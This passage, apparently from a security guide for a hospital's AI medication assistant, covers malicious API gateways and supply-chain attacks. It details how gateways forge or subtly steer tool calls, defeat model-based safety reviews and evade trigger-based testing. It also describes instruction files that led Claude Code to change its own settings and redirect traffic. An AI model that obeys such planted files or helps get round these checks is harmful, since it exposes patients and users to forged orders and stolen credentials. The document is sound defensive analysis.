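| Drug | Must be in the hospital's drug list | A drug the hospital does not use |
| Dose | Must have a unit and fit the patient's weight and kidney function | 132 milligrams for the patient in bed 12 |
| Interval | Must be one that pharmacists approved for the drug | Every hour |
| Comment | Plain text with a length limit and no line breaks | Text that would create a false log entry |

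For the dose rule, the connector should read the weight and its unit straight from the patient's record. If it reused the number it had sent to the model, the pounds error would make 132 milligrams look correct. With a tolerance of 10%, the rule would accept 54 to 66 milligrams for this patient and reject both 132 and 72, which is 20% too high. Pharmacists would have to write a rule for each drug, so they could start with those that cause the most harm when the dose is wrong.

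If the connector vendor will not add these rules, the hospital can write a small program that enforces them between the orchestrator and the connector. It can do this because it hosts the connector itself.

### Granting the narrowest permissions

The connector's current login can open every chart. It would be better to follow Red Hat's principle that an agent should be able to do only what its user may do. Otherwise the server may become a "confused deputy", a program that uses its own broad access on behalf of someone who lacks it. For example, a nurse without permission to see psychiatric notes could get them by asking the assistant.

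Following this principle is not enough, because the tokens stolen from Mittwald also had only their owners' rights. The hospital can go further by having the records system issue a token when a doctor opens a patient's chart. The token would work for that patient only, allow reading and drafting but not signing, and expire after perhaps 15 minutes. An attacker inside the connector could still collect tokens as doctors used it, but would get only the charts of patients doctors asked about during the attack. Doctors could no longer ask the assistant to compare patients across a ward, but the hospital could offer that through a separate read-only tool.

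The connector should also accept connections only from the vendor's orchestrator, after checking a certificate, and should be able to contact only the records system. Staff can test the limit on incoming connections by trying to reach the connector from an ordinary internet connection.

### Testing in isolation

All of these tests should be run on a disposable machine with a copy of the records system, invented patients and no real passwords. Four servers damaged the computer that Ananto and colleagues used for testing. One deleted files outside its folder, and another started new processes without limit.

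Staff should first start the connector without calling any tool and leave it running for a day, while software outside the test machine records every connection the connector attempts. The test machine should have the same operating system as the production machine, because some malware runs on only one system. Staff can also leave fake passwords on the test machine and search the recorded traffic for them. A clean result is weak evidence that a supplier is honest, because a dishonest supplier's code could recognize a test machine and stay inactive.

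Next, staff send the connector well-formed calls that break each rule in the table. They should inspect the copied records after each call, because a tool can return an error message after filing the order. Automated testing is worth repeating. Three identical runs of ToFu each reported about 430 possible bugs, but only 342 appeared in all three. Another 22 of the confirmed bugs appeared only in longer tests, after 111 seconds to 70 minutes. The connector has only a few tools, so the hospital has time to test each one for several hours.

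ToFu makes one call at a time, so staff also need to test calls made in sequence and simultaneously. For example, they can open one patient's chart and then try to file an order for a different patient, or have two doctors use the connector at once and check that neither receives the other's data.

A connector can reject every hostile argument and still return wrong data. The copied records should therefore include some weights in kilograms, some in pounds, some several years old and some missing. The connector should return each weight with its unit and date, and report a missing weight as missing instead of zero. This test would catch the pounds error before a doctor saw it.

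Test results apply only to the version that staff tested. Staff should keep a copy of that version and install from it, because a command that downloads the latest package at each start could bring in untested code. After every update, they should repeat the tests and compare the tool descriptions with the approved ones, since attackers can also plant instructions in the descriptions.

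## Securing the gateways that carry requests and responses

The connector's rules would reject an order for 132 milligrams, but they can't verify that an acceptable order came from the model. Every tool call passes through the gateway on its way to the orchestrator, so a compromised gateway could change 60 milligrams to 66, which is within the connector's 10% tolerance. It could also rewrite the sentence the doctor reads, which the connector never receives.

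### Why encryption does not protect the answer

Transport Layer Security (TLS), the standard encryption for web traffic, protects one connection at a time. A request that goes through a gateway uses two connections, and the gateway holds the text in readable form between them. The gateway's operator can therefore change the text without having to break the encryption, unlike a stranger on the network. Stricter certificate checks don't prevent this, because they confirm only that the orchestrator has reached the right gateway.

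*Rewriting the Response Path* (Luo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) separates the text in an answer that a person reads from the part that software runs, such as a tool call. A safe client would run a tool call only after verifying that the model produced it. Current clients skip this check because providers don't sign their tool calls, so they also run any substitute in the correct format. Encrypting everything between the client and the provider would prevent substitution, but the gateway could no longer read the fields it needs to choose a provider.

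A request may also pass through several gateways. *Your Agent Has a Middleman You Didn't Vet* (Crosley, 2026) recounts an example from *Your Agent Is Mine* (Liu, Shou and colleagues, 2026). A developer buys access from a reseller on Taobao, a Chinese marketplace. The reseller buys from a larger aggregator. The aggregator uses the commercial gateway OpenRouter, which forwards the request to the company running the model. Each of these companies can read and change the whole exchange, but the developer configures only the first connection and can't see the others.

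### What 428 commodity gateways did

Liu and colleagues bought access to 28 paid gateways from online storefronts and collected 400 free ones from public communities. They connected a coding agent to each, gave it programming tasks in an isolated environment, and ran every tool call that came back while recording network connections and file changes. They also let planted credentials pass through the gateways, including keys for Amazon's cloud service that alerted the researchers if anyone used them.

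The study divides attacks into two classes. In payload injection, the gateway rewrites a tool call, for example by replacing an installer's address with one the attacker controls. In secret exfiltration, it copies passwords and keys from the traffic without changing it, so the client sees no sign of the theft.

Two variants of payload injection are harder to catch. A gateway can replace a package name with a near-identical one, such as "requests" with "reqeusts", so that the command still downloads from a trusted site. Or it can inject the payload only after a trigger, such as a keyword, a time of day or a number of requests.

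| Behavior | Paid gateways (28) | Free gateways (400) |
|---|---|---|
| Injected malicious code into tool calls | 1 | 8 |
| Did so only under chosen conditions (included above) | 0 | 2 |
| Used planted AWS credentials | 0 | 17 |
| Emptied a planted cryptocurrency wallet | 0 | 1 |

One of the two conditional gateways waited for 50 requests before it injected anything, so a hospital that tested it with 50 sample orders would have seen nothing wrong and accepted it. The other acted only on projects written in Rust or Go, and only when the agent ran commands without asking a person. The counts are minimums, because other gateways may have had triggers that the researchers never set off. A count of one in 28 paid gateways is also compatible with a true rate from 0.1% to 18%, so the study can't show whether paying makes a customer safer.

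### Leaked keys and weak relays

Two further experiments examined how an honest gateway can expose its customers. In one, Liu and colleagues deliberately leaked an OpenAI key on Chinese forums and in chat groups that gateway operators use. Strangers used the key to process 100 million tokens, and the researchers could read more than seven sessions of OpenAI's coding agent, Codex. They could not always tell whether a gateway operator or someone else had reused the key.

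In the other experiment, researchers set up poorly secured relays (small gateways) on 20 domains and 20 internet addresses. Help Net Security's *Command integrity breaks in the LLM routing layer* reports more than 40,000 unauthorized access attempts from 147 addresses. Other operators then began sending their customers' traffic through these relays, probably without the customers' knowledge. About 2 billion tokens passed through, along with 99 credentials from 440 Codex sessions. In 401 of those sessions, the agent was running commands without approval, so even a crude injection would have worked.

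### How an enterprise gateway differs

Operators had built most of the free gateways from two open-source templates, and much of the sample came from Chinese-language marketplaces and communities. Liu and colleagues did not test enterprise gateways, so the 2% code-injection rate may not apply to them. An enterprise gateway has a known operator that signs contracts and can lose customers or face a lawsuit. The subcontractor terms in the hospital's contract can also prohibit an undisclosed chain of resellers.

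An enterprise gateway holds the same readable text as a commodity one, and an attacker who breaks into it can do the same things. It may also be a more attractive target, because it carries many organizations' traffic and keys.

### Changes that tests and agents miss

A rewritten tool call may not look suspicious. In an attack built by Luo and colleagues, the gateway changes one field, then uses the customer's own key to have the same model reword the surrounding text to match. When they altered fixes for bugs in Django, a web framework, 69.0% of the fixes passed the public tests but failed a hidden security test. On a benchmark of general agent tasks, the method misdirected the agent in 89.1% of cases, compared with 42.6% for prompt injection. Unlike prompt injection, the method doesn't have to persuade the model, because the gateway changes the response after the model has finished.

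Fu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Where Is the Cost of Third-Party API Routers in Agentic Software Development?*, published a follow-up in July on whether coding agents block such calls. They compared four levels of subtlety:

- Response substitution replaces the whole answer with a malicious tool call.
- Response append keeps the answer and adds a malicious call at the end.
- Polished injection inserts the call and has a language model rewrite the explanation to match.
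- Distribution alignment has the model write a new answer one token at a time, while the gateway steers the choice of each token.

At the last level, the gateway runs the model twice in parallel, once on the original request and once with instructions to include the malicious call. It picks each token from a mixture of the two sets of probabilities:

*p*(next token) = 0.75 × *p*(with malicious instructions) + 0.25 × *p*(original request)

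The result reads as one continuous answer, with no sign that someone inserted text. The method needs the model's token probabilities, so it is easiest to use with an open-weight model.

Fu and colleagues inserted 400 malicious tool calls into each of three programming tasks, for 1,200 runs per configuration. Claude Code, Codex, Cursor and OpenCode blocked none of the calls, even at stricter settings. Claude Code's planning mode is supposed to be read-only, but the restriction is an instruction to the model, so it had no effect on a call that the gateway added later. Some agents send risky actions to another model for review, but those requests went through the same gateway.

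Users would have had little warning, because the injected calls lowered the task completion rate by only 0.9 to 7.3 percentage points across four models used with Claude Code.

The study left out settings where a person approves each action, so the 0% applies to agents that work unattended. It also used only three tasks and ran each combination once. In the hospital, a doctor signs every order and would catch an obviously wrong dose, but probably not one that is 10% too high.

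### An honest gateway under an attacker's control

LiteLLM is a widely used open-source gateway that many organizations run themselves. In February 2026, a month before attackers published malicious versions of its package, researchers reported three flaws to its maker. Obsidian Security's *Breaking LiteLLM* explains that the flaws together let an ordinary user become an administrator and run any code on the server. The complete set of fixes was released on April 25.

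The researchers then showed what an attacker could do from there with callbacks, a standard LiteLLM feature. A callback is code that LiteLLM runs on every request and answer, normally for tasks such as logging. Callbacks load from a configuration file and don't appear on the administration page.

In the demonstration, a developer used Claude Code through the compromised gateway, with an automated safety check approving each action. The developer typed only "hello". The callback replaced the model's answer with a forged tool call. When Claude Code requested the safety check, the callback altered that request so that the action appeared allowed. Claude Code ran the call, which gave the attacker control of the developer's computer. The callback then removed the traces from the next request to the model provider.

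The hospital should not accept a screenshot of the administration page as proof that a gateway is clean. Every day, the gateway company should use a program outside the gateway to compare hashes of the running code and configuration files with approved values. A safety check by another model should connect directly to that model's provider.

Operators also need to update gateways quickly because gateways store so many keys. Crosley describes a LiteLLM flaw, fixed in August 2026, that let anyone with a valid user key make the gateway send its provider keys to a server of their choice. A Python security database added eleven LiteLLM flaws on October 1 and lists none of them as affecting version 1.97.0 or later.

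### Instruction files that redirect traffic

An attacker can also insert a gateway where the customer never had one, because the address a coding agent connects to is a setting that can be changed. Coding agents automatically read instruction files in their working folder. Forever Security's *Markdown Is the New Executable*, published in October 2026, describes a malicious instruction file that the company found on a customer's computer. A website can put such a file in the Downloads folder without the user clicking anything.

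That file tried to make Codex install a malicious package. The researchers then wrote a similar file for Claude Code. In about half of their tests, Claude Code changed its own settings and connected to the researchers' server instead of Anthropic's, according to *A backdoored extension and malicious instruction files in AI coding tools* (2026). The connection exposed the user's login token, which an attacker could use to take over the account. Nobody has reported finding the Claude Code version on a customer's computer.

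The assistant vendor should store the gateway's address in a file that the orchestrator can read but not change. A firewall should also limit the orchestrator's outgoing connections to approved addresses. The vendor's programmers need the same protection on their computers, since an attacker who redirected their coding agents could alter the orchestrator's code.

### A release that moved system messages

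Gateways translate requests between providers' formats, and a translation mistake can affect every customer at once. *Incident Report* (Wang, Dholakia and Jaffer, 2026) describes a case at LiteLLM, where the three work. Claude Code had started putting system messages in the middle of conversations, and older Claude models on Bedrock, Amazon's model-hosting service, rejected them. LiteLLM version 1.91.0, released on July 4, 2026, stopped the errors by moving every system message to the start of the prompt.

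This made the prompts much more expensive. When a new request begins with the same text as an earlier one, the provider reuses its stored work and charges a tenth of the normal price for that text. Reuse stops at the first difference. Claude Code added a system message about every three turns, and each one now changed the beginning of the prompt, so the provider had to process the conversation again.

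For the customers who reported the problem, the share of text that the provider could reuse fell from about 90% to between 25% and 45%. Storing new text for five minutes costs 1.25 times the normal price. If the provider stored everything it could not reuse, the average price of input rose from

0.90 × 0.1 + 0.10 × 1.25 = 0.215

of the normal price to between 0.73 and 0.96, or 3.4 to 4.5 times as much. Total spending doubled or tripled, a smaller rise because customers also pay for output.

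LiteLLM found no effect on the correctness of answers, and every request succeeded. A customer noticed the higher bill on July 6 and reported the cause two days later. The company released a fix on July 10. Its developers had tested the change with single messages but not with a real Claude Code session. They have since added weekly tests with longer sessions, which fail if errors, costs or the amount of reused text move outside their usual range.

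Moving a message could do more harm in a medication assistant. Suppose the orchestrator inserts a system message mid-conversation, telling the model to ignore the kidney results above because the laboratory has corrected them. If the gateway moved that message to the start of the prompt, there would be no results above it. The vendor should compare the text it sends with the text the provider receives whenever the gateway changes version. It can also track the share of reused text every day, since a sudden fall may mean something is altering the prompts.

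### Direct connections and client-side checks

The surest defense against a bad gateway is to connect directly to the model provider. The vendor would then have to manage each provider's keys and bills itself, and would lose automatic switching to another provider during an outage. This may be an acceptable tradeoff for the hospital's assistant, because it uses one model and doctors can write orders without it. Companies that use many models, or work where a provider offers no direct access, would lose more without a gateway.

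Liu and colleagues tested three defenses that a client can add by itself, Luo and colleagues tested answers signed by the provider, and Xie and colleagues tested a gateway sealed in trusted hardware. The studies used different attacks, so their results are not directly comparable.

| Defense | Result in tests | Cost | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy gate that blocks by default | Blocked all 1,000 malicious commands | Blocked 1.0% of harmless commands | An attacker who knew the rules always got through |
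| Anomaly screening | Flagged 89.0% of plain injections and about half of the harder variants | 6.7% false alarms | Has no original answer for comparison |
| Client-side log | Blocks nothing | About 1.26 kilobytes per entry | Useful only after an incident |
| Answers signed by the provider | Rejected every altered answer | 0.0167% more delay | No major provider offers them |
| Gateway sealed in trusted hardware | Blocked all four types of attack | About 6 milliseconds per request | Someone must audit the code inside |

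The policy gate allowed commands to download only from listed sites and install only listed packages. An attacker could get around it by hosting the malicious file on a listed site. Fu and colleagues tried a similar gate on a wider range of attacks, including some that edited a program to add bugs, which a list of sites and packages can't catch. It blocked only 31% to 44% of the attacks. A gate suits the hospital better because the hospital's assistant needs only two tools, and the orchestrator can refuse all others. The gate would still accept a forged order with a plausible dose.

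Anomaly screening flags commands with unusual features. If one tool call in 10,000 is malicious, a false-alarm rate of 6.7% means about 670 false alarms for every malicious call. When the researchers lowered the false-alarm rate to 1%, screening caught 43.5% of plain injections and almost none of the package swaps.

Fu and colleagues also had a second model review each pending command over a direct connection. The four models tested in this role blocked between 39% and 64% of malicious calls, depending on the model and how subtle the attack was. Three of them did clearly worse against polished answers than against crude substitutions. Between 9% and 53% of the calls they blocked were harmless.

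A log shows which orders passed through a gateway if the company running it later proves dishonest, though it can't block anything. The vendor should keep the log where the gateway company can't edit it. If the model provider keeps its own records, staff can compare them with the log to find altered answers.

### Answers signed by the provider

A provider's signature would supply the missing proof of origin. In email, the sending server similarly signs a message so that the receiving server can detect changes made along the way. Luo and colleagues built such a system, sign-c, and tested it on a widely used open-source gateway.

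The provider's software converts the tool call to a standard form and signs that form, because honest gateways often change the formatting, which would invalidate a signature on the raw text. A small program beside the client checks the signature before the agent receives the call. It also records which connections should carry signatures, so a gateway can't avoid the check by removing the signature. Outgoing requests carry a signature too.

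Liu and colleagues propose that the signature also cover a one-time number from the client. Without it, a gateway could save a signed order and return it in answer to a later question.

Signatures on tool calls neither stop a gateway from reading the traffic nor protect the text for the doctor, although sign-c has an optional layer that encrypts the body of the message. The larger obstacle is that the hospital can't add signatures without the model provider's help. *Toward Trustworthy LLM Router Ecosystems* argues that defenses have to benefit users, gateways and providers, and proposes introducing them in stages that each bring an immediate gain.

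### How AEGIS seals a gateway

Xie and colleagues designed AEGIS to work without the provider's help. It uses an enclave, an isolated area of a computer that even the computer's administrator can't read or change. The hardware calculates a measurement, which is a hash of the exact program in the enclave. Through remote attestation, it can send a signed statement of that measurement to a distant client. The process has six steps:

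1. The operator publishes the source code and build instructions for the program in the enclave. It signs them together with the measurement and records them in a public log that nobody can quietly rewrite.
2. The client's staff review the code and build the program themselves. If they get the same measurement, they save it as *m*\*, the only value they will accept.
3. At the start of a session, a small program on the client's side, called the sidecar, sends the enclave a new random number *n*. The enclave returns a statement, signed by the hardware, that contains its measurement, the number and a hash of the certificate for the encrypted connection.
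4. The sidecar checks that the measurement equals *m*\*, the number equals *n* and the hash matches the connection in use. It sends the prompt only if all three are correct.
5. The rest of the gateway, outside the enclave, checks the customer's account and chooses a provider by name. The enclave looks up the address in its own built-in list, so the operator can't direct the prompt elsewhere.
6. The enclave forwards the request unchanged, returns the answer unchanged and reports only usage figures for billing.

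The random number prevents the operator from replaying an old statement, and the certificate hash prevents the operator from showing a genuine statement while the connection ends at another program. Some earlier sealed gateways let the client verify them only after it has sent its prompt, which is too late to keep the prompt secret if the check fails.

In AEGIS, the code that handles readable text is 851 lines long. Xie and colleagues kept it short by leaving accounts, billing and scheduling outside the enclave. By a broader count, AEGIS has 1,236 lines and the most similar open gateway has 10,434.

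AEGIS added a median of 5.7 milliseconds to a small request. Just forwarding the request took 3.7 of those, and the enclave added the other 2.0. The delay grew to 52 milliseconds for a 1-megabyte request and 183 for a 4-megabyte one. Starting a session took another 12 milliseconds. The model takes about a second to answer, so a doctor would not notice the delay.

### What a sealed gateway leaves open

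Attestation proves which code is running, but not that the code is benign. A dishonest operator could publish a program that leaks prompts, and the hardware would correctly attest to it, so the guarantee depends on the review in step 2. Xie and colleagues tested how easy that review is by planting ten faults in the code. Codex found eight, Claude Code found all ten, and neither reported a fault in the clean version. A skilled attacker would hide a fault more carefully. The 851 lines also exclude the enclave toolkit and the build tools, which need their own review.

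The operator can still learn something from the encrypted traffic through a side channel. Models send answers in small pieces, and the size of each encrypted piece reveals roughly how long its text is. Earlier research reconstructed parts of answers from such sizes and timings. A gateway operator is well placed to do this because it sees every connection and can practice on its own accounts. Padding each piece to a fixed size would hide the lengths, but the prototype doesn't do this. The security claims also exclude physical attacks on the hardware and attacks on the processor's design, which have defeated other enclaves.

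AEGIS protects traffic only until it reaches the next company. One of the three services tested was OpenRouter, which is itself a gateway and received everything in readable form. The operator can also refuse or delay requests. The enclave doesn't translate between providers' formats, which rules out a fault like LiteLLM's in July but means the client has to produce the right format for each provider.

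In the hospital's assistant, the gateway's client is the vendor's orchestrator, so the vendor would run the sidecar and review the code. The hospital could ask for the saved measurement and for an independent expert's review of the matching code. But AEGIS is a research prototype, whereas the hospital can ask for a direct connection now. If the vendor insists on a gateway, the hospital should tighten the connector's dose tolerance for the most dangerous drugs, because that tolerance limits how far off the dose in a forged order can be.

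## Learning from attacks on the software supply chain

The hospital could vet every component and still install malicious code in a routine update. A program's supply chain includes everything used to build and deliver it, such as outside packages, build tools and download sites. An attacker who compromises one supplier can reach all of its customers. Attackers compromised LiteLLM, the open-source gateway, twice in 2026, and outside researchers reconstructed the first attack almost minute by minute.

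### How a security scanner exposed LiteLLM

LiteLLM tests and publishes its code through an automated pipeline. In March 2026, one job in that pipeline ran Trivy, an open-source program that scans software for known vulnerabilities. *TeamPCP Compromises LiteLLM* (Proulx, 2026) reports that a hacking group called TeamPCP published a malicious version of Trivy on March 19. The group also redirected 75 of the 76 version labels on Trivy's GitHub add-on, so projects that specified an older version could get malicious code too. That code stole credentials from the computers it ran on.

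*Security Townhall Updates*, by LiteLLM's chief executive and technology chief (Dholakia and Jaff, 2026), lists three weaknesses in the company's pipeline. It installed the vulnerability scanner Trivy without specifying a version, all its jobs shared one environment, and that environment held permanent credentials for publishing releases. Proulx counted more than 230 secrets that the scanning job could access. They included the password for publishing to the Python Package Index (PyPI), the main public source of Python packages, even though scanning doesn't require it.

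LiteLLM and PyPI both attribute the theft to Trivy, but nobody has proved exactly how it happened. Snyk's *How a Poisoned Security Scanner Became the Key to Backdooring LiteLLM* (2026) attributes it to the GitHub add-on. But Proulx found that LiteLLM's repository did not use the add-on, and the pipeline logs from that week showed a clean version of Trivy. The malicious version may have run in another job or on a developer's computer.

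### Two releases that did not match the source

On March 24, the attackers used the stolen credential to upload LiteLLM 1.82.7 to PyPI at 10:39 UTC and version 1.82.8 thirteen minutes later. They bypassed LiteLLM's pipeline, so neither version had a matching release in the public source code, where the latest release was 1.82.6.

In version 1.82.7, the malicious code ran only when a program loaded LiteLLM's gateway module. Version 1.82.8 also added a ".pth" file to the folder where Python keeps installed packages. Python reads such files every time it starts and can run code in them. Once the package was installed, the malicious code ran with every later Python program on the computer, including those that didn't use LiteLLM.

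The code collected passwords, cloud credentials, encryption keys and cryptocurrency wallets. It encrypted them and sent them to an address the attackers had registered a day earlier, which contained LiteLLM's name. It also tried to install a backdoor that checked for new instructions every five minutes.

Python's installer can check that a downloaded file has the hash PyPI lists for it. The malicious files passed this check because, as Snyk explains, the attackers had published them with genuine credentials. A lockfile that named an earlier version would have kept them out. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) says that the company's official Docker image, a ready-to-run copy of the gateway, was safe because its build specified exact package versions.

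### Discovery through a crash

Callum McMahon of the company FutureSearch was testing an MCP server in Cursor, an AI code editor. At 10:58 the editor downloaded the server, which depended on LiteLLM, so it also downloaded the malicious version, though McMahon had not chosen to install LiteLLM.

Because of a programming mistake, the attackers' code started a new copy of Python, which read the same file and started another copy, and so on. FutureSearch counted about 11,000 processes before McMahon had to restart the frozen computer at 11:09. The restart happened to interrupt the backdoor's installation. McMahon first suspected a runaway loop in Claude Code, then used Claude Code to investigate and found the malicious file by 11:40. A public warning appeared on LiteLLM's GitHub page at 11:48.

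### Interference with the warning

The attackers also controlled the GitHub account of LiteLLM's chief executive, and at 12:49 they used it to close the warning without comment. They buried the warning in filler comments as well. Proulx found that 293 of the 334 comments were phrases such as "Thanks, that helped!", posted from 123 accounts. Many of these accounts belonged to real developers, and 52 were more than six years old, so the attackers had probably stolen their logins. At least 72% of the accounts had also posted filler on a warning about Trivy.

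Minutes later, the attackers made 70 of the company's private repositories public in just over three minutes. Some contained the settings of customers' live deployments, so those customers had to replace credentials even if they had never installed the malicious versions.

The attackers couldn't control every channel. Other developers opened a second warning and discussed the attack on the forum Hacker News, and PyPI received 13 reports through its own reporting system. PyPI then quarantined the package, which stopped new downloads. A hospital that relied only on LiteLLM's own page would have found a closed warning full of thank-you messages. Hospitals should also subscribe to at least one source of security alerts that their suppliers don't run.

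### Reconciling the times and download counts

| Source | Time available | Downloads |
|---|---|---|
| LiteLLM | About 40 minutes | Not given |
| FutureSearch's follow-up | 46 minutes | 47,000 |
| PyPI | 2 hours 32 minutes | More than 119,000 |
| Snyk | About 3 hours | Not given |

PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) has the most reliable figures, because PyPI operates the site and carried out the quarantine. The figures also fit the other evidence. PyPI received its first report 1 hour and 19 minutes after the upload. Counting from 10:39, that was 11:58, and PyPI began the quarantine at about 13:11. FutureSearch downloaded a fresh malicious copy at 11:58 and emailed PyPI two minutes later, so the package cannot have disappeared after 40 or 46 minutes. LiteLLM told anyone who had installed or upgraded the package before 16:00 to check their systems, which is a sensible margin for an investigation.

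The figure of 47,000 downloads comes from FutureSearch's *LiteLLM Hack*. It covers 46 minutes, or about 1,020 downloads a minute, compared with about 780 a minute in PyPI's figures. The two counts are compatible if FutureSearch's covers only part of the period. Neither is a count of victims, because one automated system can download a package many times and version 1.82.7 did nothing until a program loaded the gateway.

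PyPI also used the count to estimate how many users install whatever version is newest. LiteLLM normally has about 1,700 installations a minute, so the share that received a malicious version was roughly

119,000 / (152 minutes × 1,700) = 0.46.

PyPI estimates it at 40–50%. Many of these users may not have known they had LiteLLM installed. FutureSearch found 2,337 packages that depend on it, and 88% of them allowed the malicious versions.

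### Where the March attack could have been stopped

LiteLLM could have stopped the attack by running the Trivy scanner in a separate environment without the publishing password. Specifying an exact, known version of Trivy would probably have worked too. PyPI recommends that projects replace permanent passwords with its Trusted Publishers system, which issues credentials that expire quickly, so a thief would have to use one almost immediately.

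Users could have protected themselves with a lockfile or a dependency cooldown, a setting that makes the installer ignore very new releases. PyPI gives the example of a three-day cooldown, and these versions were available for less than three hours. A cooldown also delays urgent security fixes, so users need a way to make exceptions. Cooldowns help only if somebody else examines new releases in the meantime. Security companies scan PyPI, but this discovery began with someone who installed the package within minutes of its release.

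### The second attack on LiteLLM

After March, LiteLLM separated the jobs in its pipeline, adopted Trusted Publishers and began signing its Docker images. On October 21, the improved pipeline built, signed and published a malicious version, 1.107.0.

*The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release* (Wang, 2026) traces the attack to May 27, when the company accidentally published a file containing the master key to an experimental tool for running AI agents. Staff quickly removed the file and noted that they had to revoke its keys, but they never revoked this one. An attacker used it on October 10, 136 days later.

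The tool contained a GitHub token, which it used to propose code changes. The token belonged to the owner of LiteLLM's GitHub organization, gave full control of every repository, and bypassed the second login step. The attacker used it to run automated jobs that collected more secrets, including the tokens of two engineers. Zanki (2026), in *New Evidence Shows LiteLLM Secret-Stealing Workflows Ran 11 Days Before Supply Chain*, found traces of these jobs, so LiteLLM could have noticed the intruder well before the release.

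Normally, one engineer had to start each release and a special account, locked to a device in the office, had to approve it. That week, LiteLLM had relaxed the rule so that any two engineers could release urgent fixes. The attacker proposed a change that would make the pipeline use malicious code from another repository, but could not get it approved. The attacker then used the owner's token to switch off the restrictions, made the change, started the release as one engineer and approved it as the other. Wang notes that the owner's token could have removed the office-device rule anyway.

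Revoking the leaked key in May would have stopped this attack. Limiting the token to proposing changes would have made the key much less useful. The signature didn't help, because it proved only that LiteLLM's pipeline had produced the release. In November, LiteLLM stopped using a stored signing key, so there is no longer one to steal, but someone who took over the pipeline could still produce a signed release.

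*LiteLLM 1.107.0 war ein Credential-Stealer* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that the malicious version was on PyPI from 11:39 to 13:23 UTC. This time the attack also reached the official Docker images. For almost another hour, anyone who requested the "latest" or "main-stable" image got the malicious one, while customers who had pinned an earlier version were safe.

Martin (2026), in *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users*, reports that the security company Wiz estimated about 49,000 downloads. Within four and a half hours of the upload, the attacker was testing which AI models stolen Amazon credentials could access, so a victim who waited until the next morning to replace its keys would have been too late.

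### Compromised builds and compromised maintainers

Two older attacks show why the people who write software and the machines that build it need different checks. In September 2019, hackers whom the US government later linked to Russian intelligence broke into SolarWinds, a maker of network-management software. That autumn they inserted test code into builds of its Orion product. In the real attack, their program waited for the company to build Orion, replaced one source file during the build and then restored the original. SolarWinds signed the resulting updates and released them in spring 2020, and about 18,000 customers received them. The security company FireEye discovered the attack in December 2020 while investigating a breach of its own systems.

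Reviewing SolarWinds' source code would not have revealed the attack, because the source was clean. Building the product again on an independent machine and comparing the two builds could have exposed it.

Someone using the name Jia Tan contributed useful work for about two years to XZ Utils, a compression package in most versions of Linux, and became a maintainer with the right to publish releases. In early 2024, this person hid a backdoor in the package's test files. The script that activated it was in the release archive but not in the public repository. Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer, noticed that remote logins were taking about half a second longer than usual and traced the delay to the package. Most of the widely used stable versions of Linux had not yet adopted the malicious releases.

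Rebuilding XZ from its release archive would have reproduced the backdoor. Comparing the archive with the repository would have revealed the extra script, but release archives often contain extra files for harmless reasons, and a maintainer could have added the script to the repository too. A better safeguard is to require a second, independent person to review every change and release, although in LiteLLM's October attack one intruder acted as both author and reviewer.

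### An altered extension in Cursor's marketplace

A distributor can also deliver malicious code even when the publisher's own copy is clean. An altered version of Anthropic's Claude Code extension was available in Cursor's marketplace for about 11 hours on October 29, 2026. Cursor's *Security notice* says that at most 5,000 users were affected. An Anthropic employee said the company's official channels were unaffected, according to *A backdoored extension and malicious instruction files in AI coding tools*.

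The Hacker News' *Official Claude Code Extension on Cursor Marketplace Trojanized with Persistent SSH Backdoor* (2026) reports that an attacker inserted 66 lines before the extension's original code. The altered version carried Anthropic's name and a normal version number. Users trusted the marketplace to deliver what Anthropic had published, and those with automatic updates on could have received the altered version without doing anything. Researchers at the security group OpenSourceMalware disclosed the attack.

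The added code tried to give the attacker remote access to the user's computer. It usually failed because turning on the remote-login service required administrator rights the extension lacked. It still sent the attacker details about the computer, including the names of settings that looked like passwords or keys, but not their values.

Cursor removed the extension, replaced its own keys and rebuilt the marketplace. In its first notice, it listed only version 2.1.313 and said there was no evidence that other versions were affected, but it later added 2.1.312. Customers who had checked only for 2.1.313 would have had to check again, so an early notice should not be the only basis for deciding that a system is clean.

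If Cursor had compared the package with Anthropic's own copy, or required a signature that only Anthropic could make, it could have rejected the altered package. The hospital's vendor can make the same comparison for the tools its programmers use.

### The Binance theft

Hackers stole about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance in late October 2026. The FBI blamed North Korea, according to The Record's *FBI blames N. Korea's TraderTraitor for Binance theft* (2026). Futurism reported in November that Binance's investigation had found that the hackers prepared for months, using sham job interviews and hijacking an AI tool.

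In The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says* (2026), the security executive Ori Segal disputed the importance of AI in the theft. He argued that the AI tool was the only new element and that the other steps needed no AI. The tool was Binance's own, so the risk came from the victim's use of AI rather than the attacker's.

Segal is right that calling this an AI attack would distract from the sham interviews, which require defenses unrelated to AI. But the hijacked tool could still have been essential if the attackers could not have reached the same systems without it.

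The theft is not strictly a supply-chain attack, because the tool came from inside the company, but the attackers did exploit software that the company's other systems already trusted. A company can limit such a tool by giving it narrow permissions and requiring approval for large transfers through a system the tool can't reach. In the hospital, the doctor's signature in the records system provides this approval, as long as the assistant can't sign orders itself.

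### Which checks would have worked

No single check would have stopped all five attacks that came through suppliers.

| Attack | Time until discovery or removal | Three-day wait | Checking the signature | Comparing the release with its source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SolarWinds | About nine months | No | No, SolarWinds had signed it | Only by rebuilding it independently |
| XZ Utils | About five weeks | No | No, a maintainer had signed it | Yes, with careful reading |
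| LiteLLM, March | 2 hours 32 minutes | Yes | Not available yet | Yes |
| LiteLLM, October | 1 hour 44 minutes on PyPI | Yes | No, the pipeline had signed it | Probably |
| Cursor extension | 11 hours | Yes | Only with Anthropic's own signature | Yes, using Anthropic's copy |

A short wait has little downside and would have stopped all three of the 2026 attacks. The sample is biased, though, because researchers can describe only attacks that somebody found. An attacker who expected customers to wait three days could program the malicious code to stay inactive for four.

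The hospital installs the records connector's updates itself, so it can apply the wait. The assistant vendor and the gateway company update their own software, so the hospital would have to require the wait by contract. Urgent security fixes need a faster route, in which someone compares the new release with its source before installing it. Provenance records, which tie a release to its source and build process, can make that comparison easier.

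Luck played a large part in finding these attacks, since McMahon's computer crashed and Freund happened to be measuring performance. More careful malware might have stayed hidden for months. A firewall that allowed outgoing connections only to approved addresses would have blocked the theft in both LiteLLM attacks, even if nobody had identified the malware. The attackers used addresses that resembled LiteLLM's own, which a person reading a log could mistake for the real ones, but the firewall would have rejected them because they didn't exactly match an approved address.

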